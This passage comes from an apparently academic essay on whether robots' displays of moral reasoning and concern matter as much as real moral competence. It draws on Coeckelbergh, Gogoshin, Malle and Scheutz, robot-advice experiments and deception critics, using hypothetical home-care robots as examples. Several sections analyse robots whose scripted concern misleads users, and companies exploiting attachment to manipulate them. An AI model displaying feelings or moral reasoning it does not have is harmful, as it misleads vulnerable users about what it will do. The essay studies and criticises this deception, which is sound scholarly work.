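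Coeckelbergh has an answer, because he asks for emotional responses that are appropriate to the social context, not just a trembling voice. He thinks robots would have to learn these responses case by case, as people do. To show concern at the right moments, year after year, a robot would have to detect much of what a human notices through pity. It might do this without feeling pity. But this ability protects the man only if it also affects what the robot does. If it controls only the face and voice, the display is still scripted in the sense that matters here, however subtle it is.

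### Virtual blame and punishment

Coeckelbergh argues that if responsibility is virtual, blame and punishment should be virtual too. On the standard account, nobody can punish a thing that cannot have an unpleasant experience. Virtual punishment requires only that the robot appear to have one, so designers could build a robot that looks unhappy when people scold it. He seems to stop at virtual punishment because people who know only how an agent appears are in no position to inflict real suffering on it.

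He is not enthusiastic about the idea. Its one advantage is that angry people could satisfy their wish for revenge without necessarily hurting anyone. But he doubts that satisfying this wish is a worthy aim, and suspects that a theatre of punishment would make society less humane. The man's daughter might feel better after shouting at Fluent until it hung its head, but unless someone also changed the software, her father would be in the same danger the next day.

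Coeckelbergh applies the restriction to humans as well as to dogs and robots. This is awkward, because if people only ever have virtual responsibility, no court should really punish anyone. He concludes only that courts should be very cautious about holding people responsible and about deciding that punishment is the best response. Some readers will welcome the stronger conclusion. But anyone who thinks prison can be just for a person and senseless for a robot needs a difference between them beyond appearance. The obvious candidate is that the person can suffer, which is a fact about their inner life.

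### The argument from responsibility practices

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, reaches a bolder conclusion and drops the word "virtual". The argument starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be a fitting target for practices such as resentment, praise and punishment. Gogoshin argues that these practices require only reliable good behaviour from people.

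Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out, and his resentment hurts the man, which gives him a reason to turn up next time. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the hurt isn't what made it wrong. If the man does turn up next time, nobody can tell whether he cares about promises or about being resented. Gogoshin adds that people seldom ask for someone's reasons unless he has done something wrong, and that the answers are often invented afterwards.

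So blame and praise train people to behave well, much as programming makes a robot behave well, but cannot directly make them act for moral reasons. Gogoshin calls the capacity to act for such reasons moral autonomy, and suspects that many adults who are held responsible don't have enough of it. If society treats these adults as responsible, it should also treat a robot as responsible if it can reliably follow the moral rules of its role. Gogoshin leaves it to others to determine whether engineers can build such a robot, but finds some encouragement in self-driving cars.

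The two arguments favour different robots. Gogoshin's standard is reliable moral performance, which a robot could meet without displaying any moral reasoning. Terse qualifies if it reliably does the right thing, even though it sounds mechanical, while Fluent fails as soon as the facts change and its behaviour doesn't. This standard therefore gives little support to the claim that looking ethical matters as much as being ethical. For Coeckelbergh, Fluent is the stronger candidate as long as it keeps up the impression of being moral.

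People's moral practices probably also depend on more than behaviour. Suppose the daughter learns that a neighbour who visited her father for years was after his money. She will think differently about every visit, although the visits were just as helpful. People also accept excuses such as accident, ignorance and duress, which all concern what the person knew or intended. Gogoshin allows that motives matter when people decide on a punishment, but says they matter little to the first reaction. Decisions about punishment and reconsidered judgements like the daughter's are also part of moral practice.

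Another difficulty is that Gogoshin defines responsible agents by their capacity to reliably behave well, and accepts that adults who consistently break moral rules lack this capacity. A lifelong swindler would then be less responsible than someone who cheats once. Most people would blame the swindler more, which suggests that they judge responsibility by some other criterion.

### What people know about one another besides behaviour

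Coeckelbergh is right that nobody observes another person's mind, but it doesn't follow that people have only outward behaviour to go on. In the related debate about what people owe to robots, John Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* defends "ethical behaviourism", the theory that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves roughly like beings that already have it. If a being has moral status, there are moral limits on how others may treat it. Being owed something differs from being answerable for something, but Danaher and Coeckelbergh both rely on the claim that people must judge other minds from the outside.

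Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that people believe in other minds because minds are the best explanation of what they observe. When a mother gives her child fruit and says she wants them to grow up healthy, the best explanation is that she loves the child and believes fruit is good for them. Similarly, people know from their own case what pain feels like and how they behave when they feel it, so pain is the best explanation when a dog shrinks from a blow.

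Someone looking for the best explanation should use all the evidence, including evidence about where the behaviour comes from. Smids argues that this includes a robot's design process, its designer's intentions, and how its physical make-up compares with human biology. The daughter knows that the neighbour has a body and brain like hers and grew up among people. If she also knows how engineers built Fluent, she can fully explain its worried speech without supposing that it is worried. Smids points out that people already reason this way, since most people who respond socially to a robot pet still say, when asked, that it has no feelings.

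People have always known that others are born, bleed and grow old as they do. This answers a defender who might object that people trusted one another long before anyone knew what a neuron was. A more serious worry is that appealing to biology would rule out every machine in advance, however well it reasoned. Smids avoids this by treating biology as evidence, not a requirement. Candid has no biology, but an engineer could still show from its software that it compares the danger with the drawbacks of disclosure.

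Danaher can also count the inner workings of a brain as behaviour, since scanners can observe them. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, examines this move with a thought experiment called Blockhead. A human life contains only finitely many distinguishable inputs and responses, so in principle someone could list them all on a chip. A creature run by that chip would behave exactly like the human while merely looking up each response. Köhler says that if a boulder were about to crush either the human or this double, one should clearly save the human. Danaher can agree, because nothing in the chip works like a brain. But his theory then grants moral status to exactly those things that have minds according to functionalism, the view that having a mind means having inner states with the right causal roles. Köhler concludes that the theory doesn't avoid questions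 about the mind. Danaher also defends behavioural evidence in *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), against Henry Shevlin's proposal to compare robots with humans and animals by their cognition.

Anyone who applies Coeckelbergh's view to moral agency faces the same choice. If inner workings count as part of how a robot appears, then Candid and Fluent appear different to anyone who reads their software, and Fluent loses its advantage over Terse. If they don't count, Blockhead is as responsible as the person it copies. Coeckelbergh would probably accept this and add that the responsibility is virtual.

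He also questions whether there is a real robot behind the appearances. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion in the living room, and he sees no obvious reason to treat the first as more real. But there is at least a practical reason. Unlike the man who sees Fluent as a companion, the engineer who sees it as a machine can predict that it will object to a safe request worded like an unsafe one.

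### Having something to lose

People also rely on each other because they know others have something to lose. If the neighbour promises to look in on the man and doesn't, she may lose his friendship, damage her reputation and feel guilty. As far as anyone knows, Fluent faces none of these risks. The difference is clear in Gogoshin's own account, because blame trains people only if it hurts them.

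Gogoshin replies that humans need the sting of blame to make them comply, whereas robots comply because they are programmed to. That may be true where the programming works. But the neighbour's wish to avoid blame also gives her a reason to work out what others would expect in situations nobody prepared her for. A robot needs some substitute for this, and a list of rules may not provide one.

After doing harm, a robot cannot feel guilty or be forgiven, so blaming it would create what Gogoshin calls a "blame vacuum", in which people may look for a scapegoat. Gogoshin replies that someone can be responsible even if it would never be appropriate to blame them, and that engineers could build robots that learn from disapproval, so that reproach changes what they do. Gogoshin also points out that injured people already get no satisfaction from some members of society, such as some people struggling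 with addiction or mental disorder. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would make amends on behalf of such people, and thinks these could also answer for robots. This would help the daughter, but once an institution answers for the robot, it's hard to see what calling the robot itself responsible adds.

Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Artificial companions*, argues that people can feel empathy for a robot companion only if it mirrors human vulnerabilities, which comes close to the idea of a shared stake. He may well be right about empathy, but mirrored vulnerability is a weaker basis for trust, because a robot can act as if it feared being switched off and still have nothing to lose.

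### When a seller designs the appearance

Human appearances are informative partly because people cannot fully control them. People blush, contradict themselves and behave differently when they think nobody is watching, and their neighbours tell others what they have seen. A manufacturer, however, can choose a robot's face, voice and vocabulary before the customer meets it. Coeckelbergh similarly compares a robot's appearance to a mask that designers can shape as they like. He expects them to choose masks that look human, or that look like animals that remind people of human infants.

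A sign is evidence of competence only if competent robots show it more often than incompetent ones. In an invented example, half of all home-care robots are morally competent, and 90 per cent of the competent ones speak with concern, but only 30 per cent of the others do. A customer who hears concern can then raise her estimate of the chance that the robot is competent from 50 to 75 per cent. If manufacturers notice that concern sells and give it to 90 per cent of the incompetent robots too, her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. This can happen without anyone wanting to cheat, as long as a caring voice costs less to build than good judgement.

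Coeckelbergh replies that designers rarely mean harm and usually just want users to accept their robots. He thinks users will happily engage with a robot as long as it doesn't seem to intend to deceive them, whatever its designer intended. He adds that deception can be harmless, as in children's films with talking rabbits. But wanting acceptance is also what leads a company to improve a robot's voice before its moral competence. And unlike a rabbit in a film, a robot may have to decide whether to report missed heart medicine. In discussing deception, critics raise the separate question of whether such a design wrongs users as well as misinforming them.

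Defenders can also point out that salesmen smile for money, and that people have learned to discount it. Users may learn to discount a robot's concern in the same way. This is a fair reply, but it implies that users should look for evidence the seller didn't design, such as independent tests or other customers' experience.

Coeckelbergh holds designers and users responsible unless a robot appears to be a moral agent, so a company might also reduce its own share of the blame by making its robot more convincing. He does leave room to ask how responsibility divides between the robot and the humans involved. His view would be safer if he added a rule that a robot's virtual responsibility never reduces its maker's, and his argument is compatible with such a rule.

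### Speaking in moral terms and relying on a robot

The argument from appearances works best as a defence of how people talk. The man may thank Fluent for its concern, or tell it that it was wrong to frighten him, without first settling any question about its mind. Correcting him every time would be pedantic. Coeckelbergh even finds it paternalistic for philosophers to tell people who get on well with a robot that their experience is an illusion.

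Relying on a robot is different, because it involves a prediction. Suppose Fluent has responded sensibly to the missed tablets for a month, and the man now considers letting it decide when to call an ambulance. If the neighbour had responded sensibly, he would have some reason to trust her in an emergency, since the same concern for him would probably guide her in both cases. But Fluent may have responded well because its phrases happened to suit the requests. Terse would be a better choice, because it estimates harm in both cases, but the man couldn't learn this from the way it talks.

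The best reply is that appearance includes conduct over time. If Fluent behaved well for years and in many unusual situations, the man would have much the same kind of evidence about it as he has about his neighbour. Gogoshin's emphasis on reliability fits this reply better than Coeckelbergh's comparison with actors and masks. Blockhead, whose list covers every situation, would be exactly as dependable as the human it copies, so a mind isn't strictly necessary for trust.

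But no real robot has such a list, and one household sees only a small, repetitive sample of what its robot might face. Someone would have to test the robot on many more cases, including some chosen to distinguish good judgement from familiar wording. People disagree about whether a moral version of the Turing test could do this. Without such tests or some knowledge of how the robot decides, the man has very little reason to let Fluent decide about the ambulance after a month of well-chosen words, though he has good reason to speak kindly to it.

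## The view that showing moral reasoning is one part of moral competence

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, would count Terse's silence about its reasons as a gap in its moral competence. In their view, moral competence consists of several abilities, including talking with others about right and wrong.

### Five elements of moral competence

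In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) listed four components of moral competence. They soon made moral vocabulary a separate component, and their *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* lists five: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment, moral decision and action, and moral communication. The list covers what ordinary people expect of one another, and they don't claim that it settles what "true" moral competence is. They also set aside consciousness and free will, which they think raise more questions than they answer.

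Norms come in levels. A rule against reading out the man's test results in front of visitors serves a broader principle of keeping confidences, which serves the value of respect. Which norms matter most depends on the place, the time and the people present. The home-care robot would have to know, for example, that it may tell a paramedic things it must not tell a neighbour. People also keep adjusting their norms as they see what others expect and punish.

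The robot would also have to know whom it works for. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot acts for the person in front of it, for the medical provider, or for the relatives who bought it. Granting the father's request for secrecy would break an arrangement if his daughter paid for the robot and he agreed that it would keep her informed, but not if he bought it himself.

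Malle and Scheutz at first thought that existing AI could handle norms in a limited setting such as home care. But in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), Malle, Bello and Scheutz concede that nobody has a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Malle and Scheutz add in *Learning How to Behave* that programmers cannot write down the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots would have to learn them. They say current robots have rudimentary moral competence at best.

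A moral vocabulary contains words for norms, violations, and responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. A robot needs it mainly to communicate. Language models now produce these words easily, so Fluent does well on this element.

Moral judgment means noticing that someone has violated a norm and working out how much they are to blame. Malle and Scheutz use the example of Sharon, who leaves a shop with a T-shirt she hasn't paid for. She may have taken it on purpose because she was homeless and needed a shirt, or by accident because she forgot to take it off in the fitting room. Similarly, if the man had promised his daughter to take his tablets and then didn't, a robot with good judgment would distinguish between forgetting them, giving them up because they made him dizzy, and stopping on his doctor's orders.

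Coeckelbergh thinks a robot needs something like emotion to notice what matters. Malle and Scheutz think it can do without emotion if it is sensitive to the same information as a human judge. But they want it to express its judgments with suitable intensity, because a cold remark about someone who hit a child could upset the people who hear it.

For moral decision and action, they require a robot to represent its options, look for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and choose an action it can still change if it learns new facts. It also has to learn from blame. If the daughter reproaches it for keeping quiet too long, the reproach must affect what it does next time. Candid and Terse weigh their options in this way, but the example doesn't show whether they learn from blame. In an interview with Brown University (2014), Malle described a harder medical case, where a cancer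 patient begs a robot for more morphine and the robot can't reach the supervising doctor.

Moral communication is the element that Terse lacks. Malle and Scheutz think people need it to regulate each other's behaviour, which they see as morality's most important social function. A robot would need to voice its judgments of others and explain its own conduct. The right explanation depends on whether it acted on purpose. If Candid decides to alert the daughter, it should tell her father what justified the decision, such as the danger he was in. If a software fault sends the message, he needs to hear what caused the fault and what could have prevented it. Malle and Scheutz also expect people to see robots as low in status, and low-status speakers are not always free to criticise. They therefore recommend that robots hold back some criticism unless safety is at stake.

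### Why communication might be "nearly as important" as moral action

Jackson and Williams make a bolder claim about moral communication in the paper with the "break her phone" example.

1. People treat machines as social partners, especially machines that talk. They expect a talking robot to have more social and cultural awareness than a mute one, whether or not it does.
2. People also expect robots to follow moral norms, and blame them for violations much as they blame other people, though perhaps less.
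3. If people see a robot as both a social and a moral agent, they treat it as a member of the community. It then helps to shape and enforce the community's norms as well as being bound by them.
4. A robot's words can have implications that nobody intended, as the question about whose phone to break does.
5. So when robots work in settings such as elder care, communicating moral reasoning properly becomes "nearly as important as ensuring moral actions".

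The third step is meant to distinguish talking robots from other machines. People judge self-driving cars morally, and if all such cars kept the same distance from the car in front, human drivers might start doing the same. But Jackson and Williams consider this influence incidental, whereas a talking robot can try to change someone's mind.

Jackson and Williams add a condition to the argument. Other researchers had warned that people may become attached to robots that feel nothing in return, which exposes them to emotional harm and manipulation. Jackson and Williams think greater moral competence would probably reduce this danger, but that the perception of moral agency without the competence could make it worse. The man might tell Fluent things he would tell nobody else because he believes it has scruples, and nothing in its software would stop it from using what he said against him. Quoting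 "nearly as important" in support of a robot that merely sounds ethical leaves out this condition.

The argument explains well why careless speech is dangerous. It supports building Candid rather than Terse, because Candid both has reasoning and communicates it. But no measurement supports the word "nearly", because Jackson and Williams don't compare the harm from bad wording with the harm from bad decisions. In the medicine case, a clumsy sentence is less likely to kill the man than a bad decision.

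The third step also needs evidence. In the refusal experiments with Pepper, people only rated how permissible a theft was, and nobody had a chance to steal anything.

### Robots that ask people to be honest

A more direct test is to give people a reason to cheat and have a robot ask them not to. Kim, Wen and colleagues did this in *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021) with 199 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants rolled a virtual die on another company's website and reported the first number they got. A one earned a bonus of 10 cents, a two earned 30 cents, and so on up to 90 cents for a five, but a six earned nothing. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, but they knew each number should come up about 17 per cent of the time.

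A small humanoid robot called NAO gave the instructions on video. It told everyone that the more they claimed, the less money there would be for the next participant. It then gave three of the four groups one more sentence of advice, drawn from a different ethical tradition for each group. The rule-based advice came from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules. The identity-based advice came from virtue ethics, which focuses on character, and the role-based advice came from Confucian role ethics, which focuses on people's duties to those around them.

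| Advice | What the robot added | Claimed a five | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 35% (18 of 51) | 10% (5 of 51) |
| Rule | cheating is morally wrong | 38% (20 of 53) | 6% (3 of 53) |
| Identity | cheating will make you a cheater | 48% (23 of 48) | 4% (2 of 48) |
| Role | a good member of the Mechanical Turk community would not cheat at others' expense | 43% (20 of 47) | 4% (2 of 47) |

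All four groups claimed far too many fives, and no kind of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. The differences also went the wrong way, with each group that heard advice claiming more fives and fewer sixes than the group that heard none. Kim and colleagues see preliminary evidence that rule-based advice works better than the other two kinds, but the rule group still claimed slightly more fives than the group without advice.

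The researchers had expected the identity-based sentence to work because, in earlier research on communication between humans, "Don't be a cheater" had discouraged cheating better than "Don't cheat". Perhaps people resent hearing this from a robot. The 2021 experiment cannot confirm this because it had no human adviser for comparison.

The experiment's groups were also small, and the researchers could detect cheating only in a group's totals. The group without advice had heard that cheating would cost the next person money, which is already something of a moral appeal, so the experiment tested whether one more sentence helped. The small stakes are less of a problem, because *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites research that people who lie about die rolls also tend to dodge fares and miss work without a reason.

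Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) then ran three studies with 1,693 people, using the same three kinds of advice. They again found no evidence that a robot's advice deterred cheating, even when they introduced the robot as having moral capacity. But people who saw more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute this to psychological reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be restricting one's freedom.

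This link is a correlation, and the people who saw moral capacity in the robot may have differed from the others in other ways. But it fits poorly with the argument that perceived moral agency gives robots influence over norms, since people who saw more moral capacity in the robot tended to comply less. Tom Williams is an author of both the argument and the honesty studies, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting results that don't help his case.

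### Reminders, dilemmas and rebukes

Robots have had slightly more success with reminders to work carefully. Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, paid 316 people to count the words "a", "an" and "the" in two old texts. Between the texts, a NAO robot reminded some participants that they were obliged to provide good data in return for payment, told others that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data, and gave the rest no moral reminder.

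Wen and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, which differed in when people filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to careful work. In three, the evidence was against the reminders affecting accuracy. In the fourth, people who had heard the reminder about their role improved more than the others, and the Bayes factor for an effect of the reminders was 15.

In this fourth version, people filled in the questionnaire between the reminder and the second text. Wen and colleagues suggest that answering it made people reflect on their role. That's plausible, but another version used the same order and showed no such improvement. That result doesn't rule out the explanation, because the version had only 55 participants, who had also answered the questionnaire at the start. Still, one success in four attempts is weak support for robots as moral teachers.

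Advice has more effect when people are unsure what is right. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. Forty-one had a robot adviser with a humanlike head, and 21 had a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million deaths.

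After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. About half the cadets moved towards that option, whether their adviser was a robot or a human. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and most of those who had moved changed their answer again, often back to their original choice. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. If the advice did cause the changes, it moved people in both directions, which suggests its influence didn't depend on whether it was right.

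In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff likewise found that moral advice from AI was as persuasive as human advice. Both altruistic and selfish advice affected people's decisions. When the AI and a human disagreed, people based their decisions on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed.

These results probably differ from those of the honesty studies because a cadet facing the war dilemma may not know the right answer, so a recommendation helps him decide. Someone who has rolled a two and wants to report a five already knows that this is dishonest. The man with the tablets could be in either position. Candid's reasons could sway him if he isn't sure whether his daughter has a right to know. But if he knows he should take the tablets and hates how they make him feel, a moral sentence from a robot may achieve very little.

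Rebukes and punishments seem to meet more resistance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments on whether people do what robots tell them. In one, people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. In another, people doing a tedious computer task protested more when a robot ran the experiment than when a human did. Giving the robot authority had mixed effects, and in one study people were more likely to comply with a robot that had no authority. This is roughly what Malle and Scheutz would expect if people see robots as low in status.

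People also seem to judge robot advisers by a harsher standard. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), 555 people read a version of the mine train story in which a repairman has to decide whether to divert the train and asks an assistant for an opinion. Participants read that the assistant was either a human or a robot, and that it advised either diverting the train or leaving it alone.

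People blamed the robot more than the human, most clearly when it advised against diverting the train. For that advice, the robot's average blame rating was 5.3 out of 10 and the human's was 3.4. On a scale from 0 to 7, people gave the robot 3.7 for moral trust and the human 4.5, but they found the two about equally capable and reliable overall. So people may believe that a robot is good at working things out and still doubt its honesty or ethics.

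Starr and colleagues excluded many participants before calculating these averages. Among those who read about the robot, they excluded the 39 per cent who rejected the idea of blaming a robot at all. The second step of Jackson and Williams's argument, that people naturally blame robots, is therefore true of many people but far from all.

Current evidence suggests that a robot's moral speech does little to make people behave better when they would rather not. This weakens the hope that robots will strengthen good norms, but a robot might still weaken norms by accident. People tempted to do wrong may accept permission more readily than criticism, even from a machine, although these experiments didn't test that. For now, the best reason to care about a robot's moral communication is to avoid misleading people about what it will do and why.

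### Whether good speech can make up for weak judgment

A list of five elements doesn't establish how much each one counts. Suppose someone gives robots up to ten points for each element. Terse might get 8 each for norms, judgment and decision, 2 for vocabulary and 0 for communication. Fluent might get 10 each for vocabulary and communication and 2 for each of the others. Both would score 26 out of 50, although the man is much safer with Terse.

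In *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, Schmiljun (2019) makes the related objection that Malle and Scheutz treat the elements of moral competence as separable objects that an engineer can change or leave out. He quotes Malle's statement that robots may have "some competences but not others". Schmiljun prefers the psychologist Georg Lind's definition of moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion instead of violence and deceit. By this definition, discussion is part of exercising moral competence, so an engineer could not add it at the end.

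Malle and Scheutz have some evidence for keeping the elements separate. Young children can often tell when someone breaks a rule long before they can follow it themselves, so at least in humans, moral judgment can develop before the ability to act on it. An engineer also needs to know which part of a robot has failed. But although one element can be present without another, more of one doesn't necessarily make up for less of another.

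Defenders of the model can reply that all the elements are jointly required. Starr and colleagues, who include Malle, describe them as requirements, so a robot would have to reach an adequate level in each. Fluent then fails because of its judgment, however well it scores for speech, and Terse fails because it explains nothing. This rules out the trade-off, but it puts both robots in the same category, which is little help to a family choosing between them. The reply also fits poorly with Malle and Scheutz's statement that a robot can be partially competent.

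In their paper on how people will regard robots, they predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations, if they perceive it to have norms and at least one of the other elements. Fluent moral talk could easily give that impression. So the bar for being treated as a moral agent is much lower than the bar for full competence, though both are based on the same five elements.

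A better reply is that some elements of moral competence depend on others. Malle and Scheutz describe moral communication as expressing one's own judgments and explaining one's own decisions. Fluent has made no judgment about the man's privacy or his safety, so it has nothing of this kind to express. It deserves a low score for communication, however good its sentences are. Terse keeps its full score for judgment even though it says nothing. So showing moral reasoning can add to a robot's competence only if the robot has done some reasoning.

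Speech can still partly make up for weak judgment. Suppose Candid weighs the danger badly because it doesn't know that the doctor stopped the tablets yesterday. It tells the man that it is worried about the missed doses, and he corrects it. Terse would decline his request because of the same mistake, and he wouldn't know what to correct. A robot with mediocre judgment that explains itself accurately may therefore serve him better than a somewhat wiser one that doesn't, as long as he is well enough to answer and the robot takes his answer into account.

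## The view that moral appearance without competence deceives people

The man can correct Candid because its explanation comes from its decision. He can't correct Fluent this way because it weighed nothing, but he has no way of knowing that. Critics of moral display consider this a form of deception. They complain that the display is false, that it harms people, and that it shifts responsibility from a robot's makers to the robot. These complaints are easy to confuse, but a person can accept one and reject the others. For instance, a false show of concern may do no harm, and a manufacturer may still blame a robot that does weigh right and wrong.

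### A robot that sounded stressed

Some of these doubts came from people building such displays. Before Matthias Scheutz worked with Malle on the elements of moral competence, he and the psychologist Charles Crowell studied a robot whose voice could express stress. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, they ask whether a robot may exploit people's expectations by pretending to have feelings.

In their experiment, a person and a robot had three minutes to find a place on an imaginary planet from which the robot could send data to a spacecraft. After one minute the robot said "I just noticed that my battery level is somewhat low" and urged the person to hurry, and it gave a similar warning a minute later. The robot's voice became more stressed with each warning for some of the 35 participants and stayed the same for others. Those who heard the stressed voice afterwards agreed more that robots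 should have their own goals and be somewhat autonomous. This was one of five survey questions, so the evidence is modest, but Scheutz had also found that a suitably emotional voice helped people finish the task faster.

Scheutz and Crowell were uneasy that the voice worked by giving people the impression that the robot was stressed and afraid. The robot's goals had become more urgent, so in some sense it was "stressed", but it felt nothing and was not aware of its own state. They concluded that displays which lead people to believe things about a machine's inner states are "to some extent deceptive", but left open whether such deception is ethical. They also worried that if people turned out to believe robots more readily than humans, companies could use the research to employ robots as salespeople.

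In 2011 Scheutz warned that a company could manipulate people into buying its products by exploiting their attachment to robots that feel nothing in return. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, take up his warning and cite evidence that people bond with robots easily. Toddlers at a day-care centre did so over five months, and adults have become attached to bomb-disposal robots and vacuum cleaners. In *Examining attachment to robots* (2022), Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, including Scheutz, still list deception and subconscious influence among the more severe risks, but want people to rethink their relationships with robots in a way that keeps the benefits of attachment.

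### Whether a false display is wrong in itself

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be deceived when nobody meant to deceive them. Sorell and Draper, critics of the deception charge, hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. If they are right, Fluent's engineers deceived no one as long as they only wanted to give it a pleasant manner.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, focus instead on the person who ends up with the false belief. They point out that a viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, because it resembles the inedible monarch. Carers give baby dolls to people with dementia, and some of these people mistake the doll for a real baby and give up their bed to it, though the toymaker didn't plan this. Likewise, Fluent deceives the man if its speech leads him to believe that it cares about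 him, whatever its makers intended.

Deception in this sense is very common, because almost anything with a face can give somebody a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this because they don't think all deception is wrong. Show robots entertain people, and a robot seal called Paro can improve the well-being of vulnerable users. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is stricter, arguing that an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is, and that it is unethical for designers to encourage one. He would presumably object to giving a distressed person with dementia a robot seal for comfort, which many relatives would find hard to accept. His objection is stronger when applied to robots that show moral reasoning, because people may act on what a robot tells them about right and wrong.

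It also matters which of the man's beliefs is false. He might think that Fluent feels worried, or only that it has compared the danger with his wish for privacy. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. Amanda Sharkey also argues that robots lack the basis for moral agency. If they are right, and if moral talk amounts to an implicit claim of moral agency, Candid's display is as false as Fluent's.

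Misselhorn (2022) argues in *Artificial Moral Agents* that arguments of this kind fall short because moral agency comes in degrees. A machine with states that function as beliefs and desires can be a moral agent in a functional sense, even if it isn't conscious of anything. This is roughly what Moor meant by an explicit agent. She adds that such a machine lacks the free will and intentionality that moral responsibility requires, and grants that moral emotions involve consciousness, which programmers may never be able to model. By her standard, Candid is a limited kind of moral agent, but Fluent is not a moral agent.

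When Candid says that the danger of the missed tablets outweighs the man's wish for secrecy, it describes a comparison its software made. The statement is true whether or not Candid counts as a moral agent, so the dispute about agency matters less for deception than one might expect. The statement misleads the man only if he also takes it as a sign that Candid feels something.

### What harm the display might do

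Sharkey and Sharkey propose judging deception in robotics by its likely effects on individuals and society, however good the intentions behind it. Believing that a robot cares could cause harm. The daughter might visit less often because Fluent seems to keep her father company, and he might confide in it without realising who else could learn what he said. People could also overestimate what a robot understands and give it decisions it cannot make well. The Sharkeys are especially concerned about robots that encourage people to believe the robots can make moral decisions. A robot minding a child, for example, would have to tell a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster, and its programmers could not anticipate every such situation.

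The Sharkeys mention a real system that resembles Candid. Anderson and colleagues programmed a robot with ethical rules for deciding whether to remind a patient to take medicine, and whether to report a patient who didn't. The Sharkeys object that such rules apply only in very limited contexts. That may be enough for a medicine robot, but if it speaks thoughtfully about tablets, it may sound as if it would be just as thoughtful about a stranger who asks for the man's bank card. So even a robot with some moral competence can mislead people if it sounds competent in more situations than it is.

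The evidence for these harms is mostly indirect. For harm to children, the Sharkeys cite the effects of deprivation in Romanian orphanages and Harlow's experiments with young monkeys left alone with wire or cloth "mothers". Both cases involved an extreme loss of care, so we can infer little from them about an adult who has both a talking robot and a daughter. The Sharkeys reply that nobody could ethically run the direct experiment on babies. That is true, but researchers can test whether adults rely too much on robots that seem ethical, and some have.

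The effects of a false display can also be a reason in its favour. If Fluent's worried speech got the man to take his tablets and Terse's curt refusal didn't, Fluent might do him more good than Terse, at least until the facts changed. The Sharkeys would require the manufacturer to prove such a benefit, much as drug companies have to, and until then would by default keep robots out of sensitive work such as care.

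### The case against building moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object to building robots that reason morally. They examine the reasons supporters give and reject every one.

Supporters say moral machines are inevitable because robots will increasingly work in places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. An AI system called Corti analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator still decides what to do.

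Supporters also hope that moral reasoning will stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that features such as lawnmower guards and lift door sensors make a machine safe without making it moral. They doubt that robots should prevent their own misuse, because judging misuse requires context. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops it from starting. Supporters hope too that machines could reason better than people, but there is no agreed standard for judging this, and people who left moral decisions to machines might lose the skill of making them.

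Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's reply about public trust is the most relevant to moral display. People feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down, but only disappointed when an object they rely on fails. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore think that people rely on machines and should not be asked to trust them as they trust a person. They also think it is inconsistent to say that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable, and then promise that the public can trust those robots.

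They particularly object to the word "moral". Borrowing a phrase from Noel Sharkey, they call it a linguistic "trojan horse" because it suggests that the robot may care about its user or have feelings. That impression could make the robot more desirable and so more profitable. Like Amanda Sharkey, they would rather speak of safe robots. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills while academics continue to study the issues.

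In the medicine case, their advice seems to favour a better version of Plain. The man, his daughter and his doctor could agree in advance how many missed doses matter and who should hear about them. This is a serious alternative because the decision stays with people who know him and he can easily understand what the robot will do. It would work less well in situations the agreement didn't cover.

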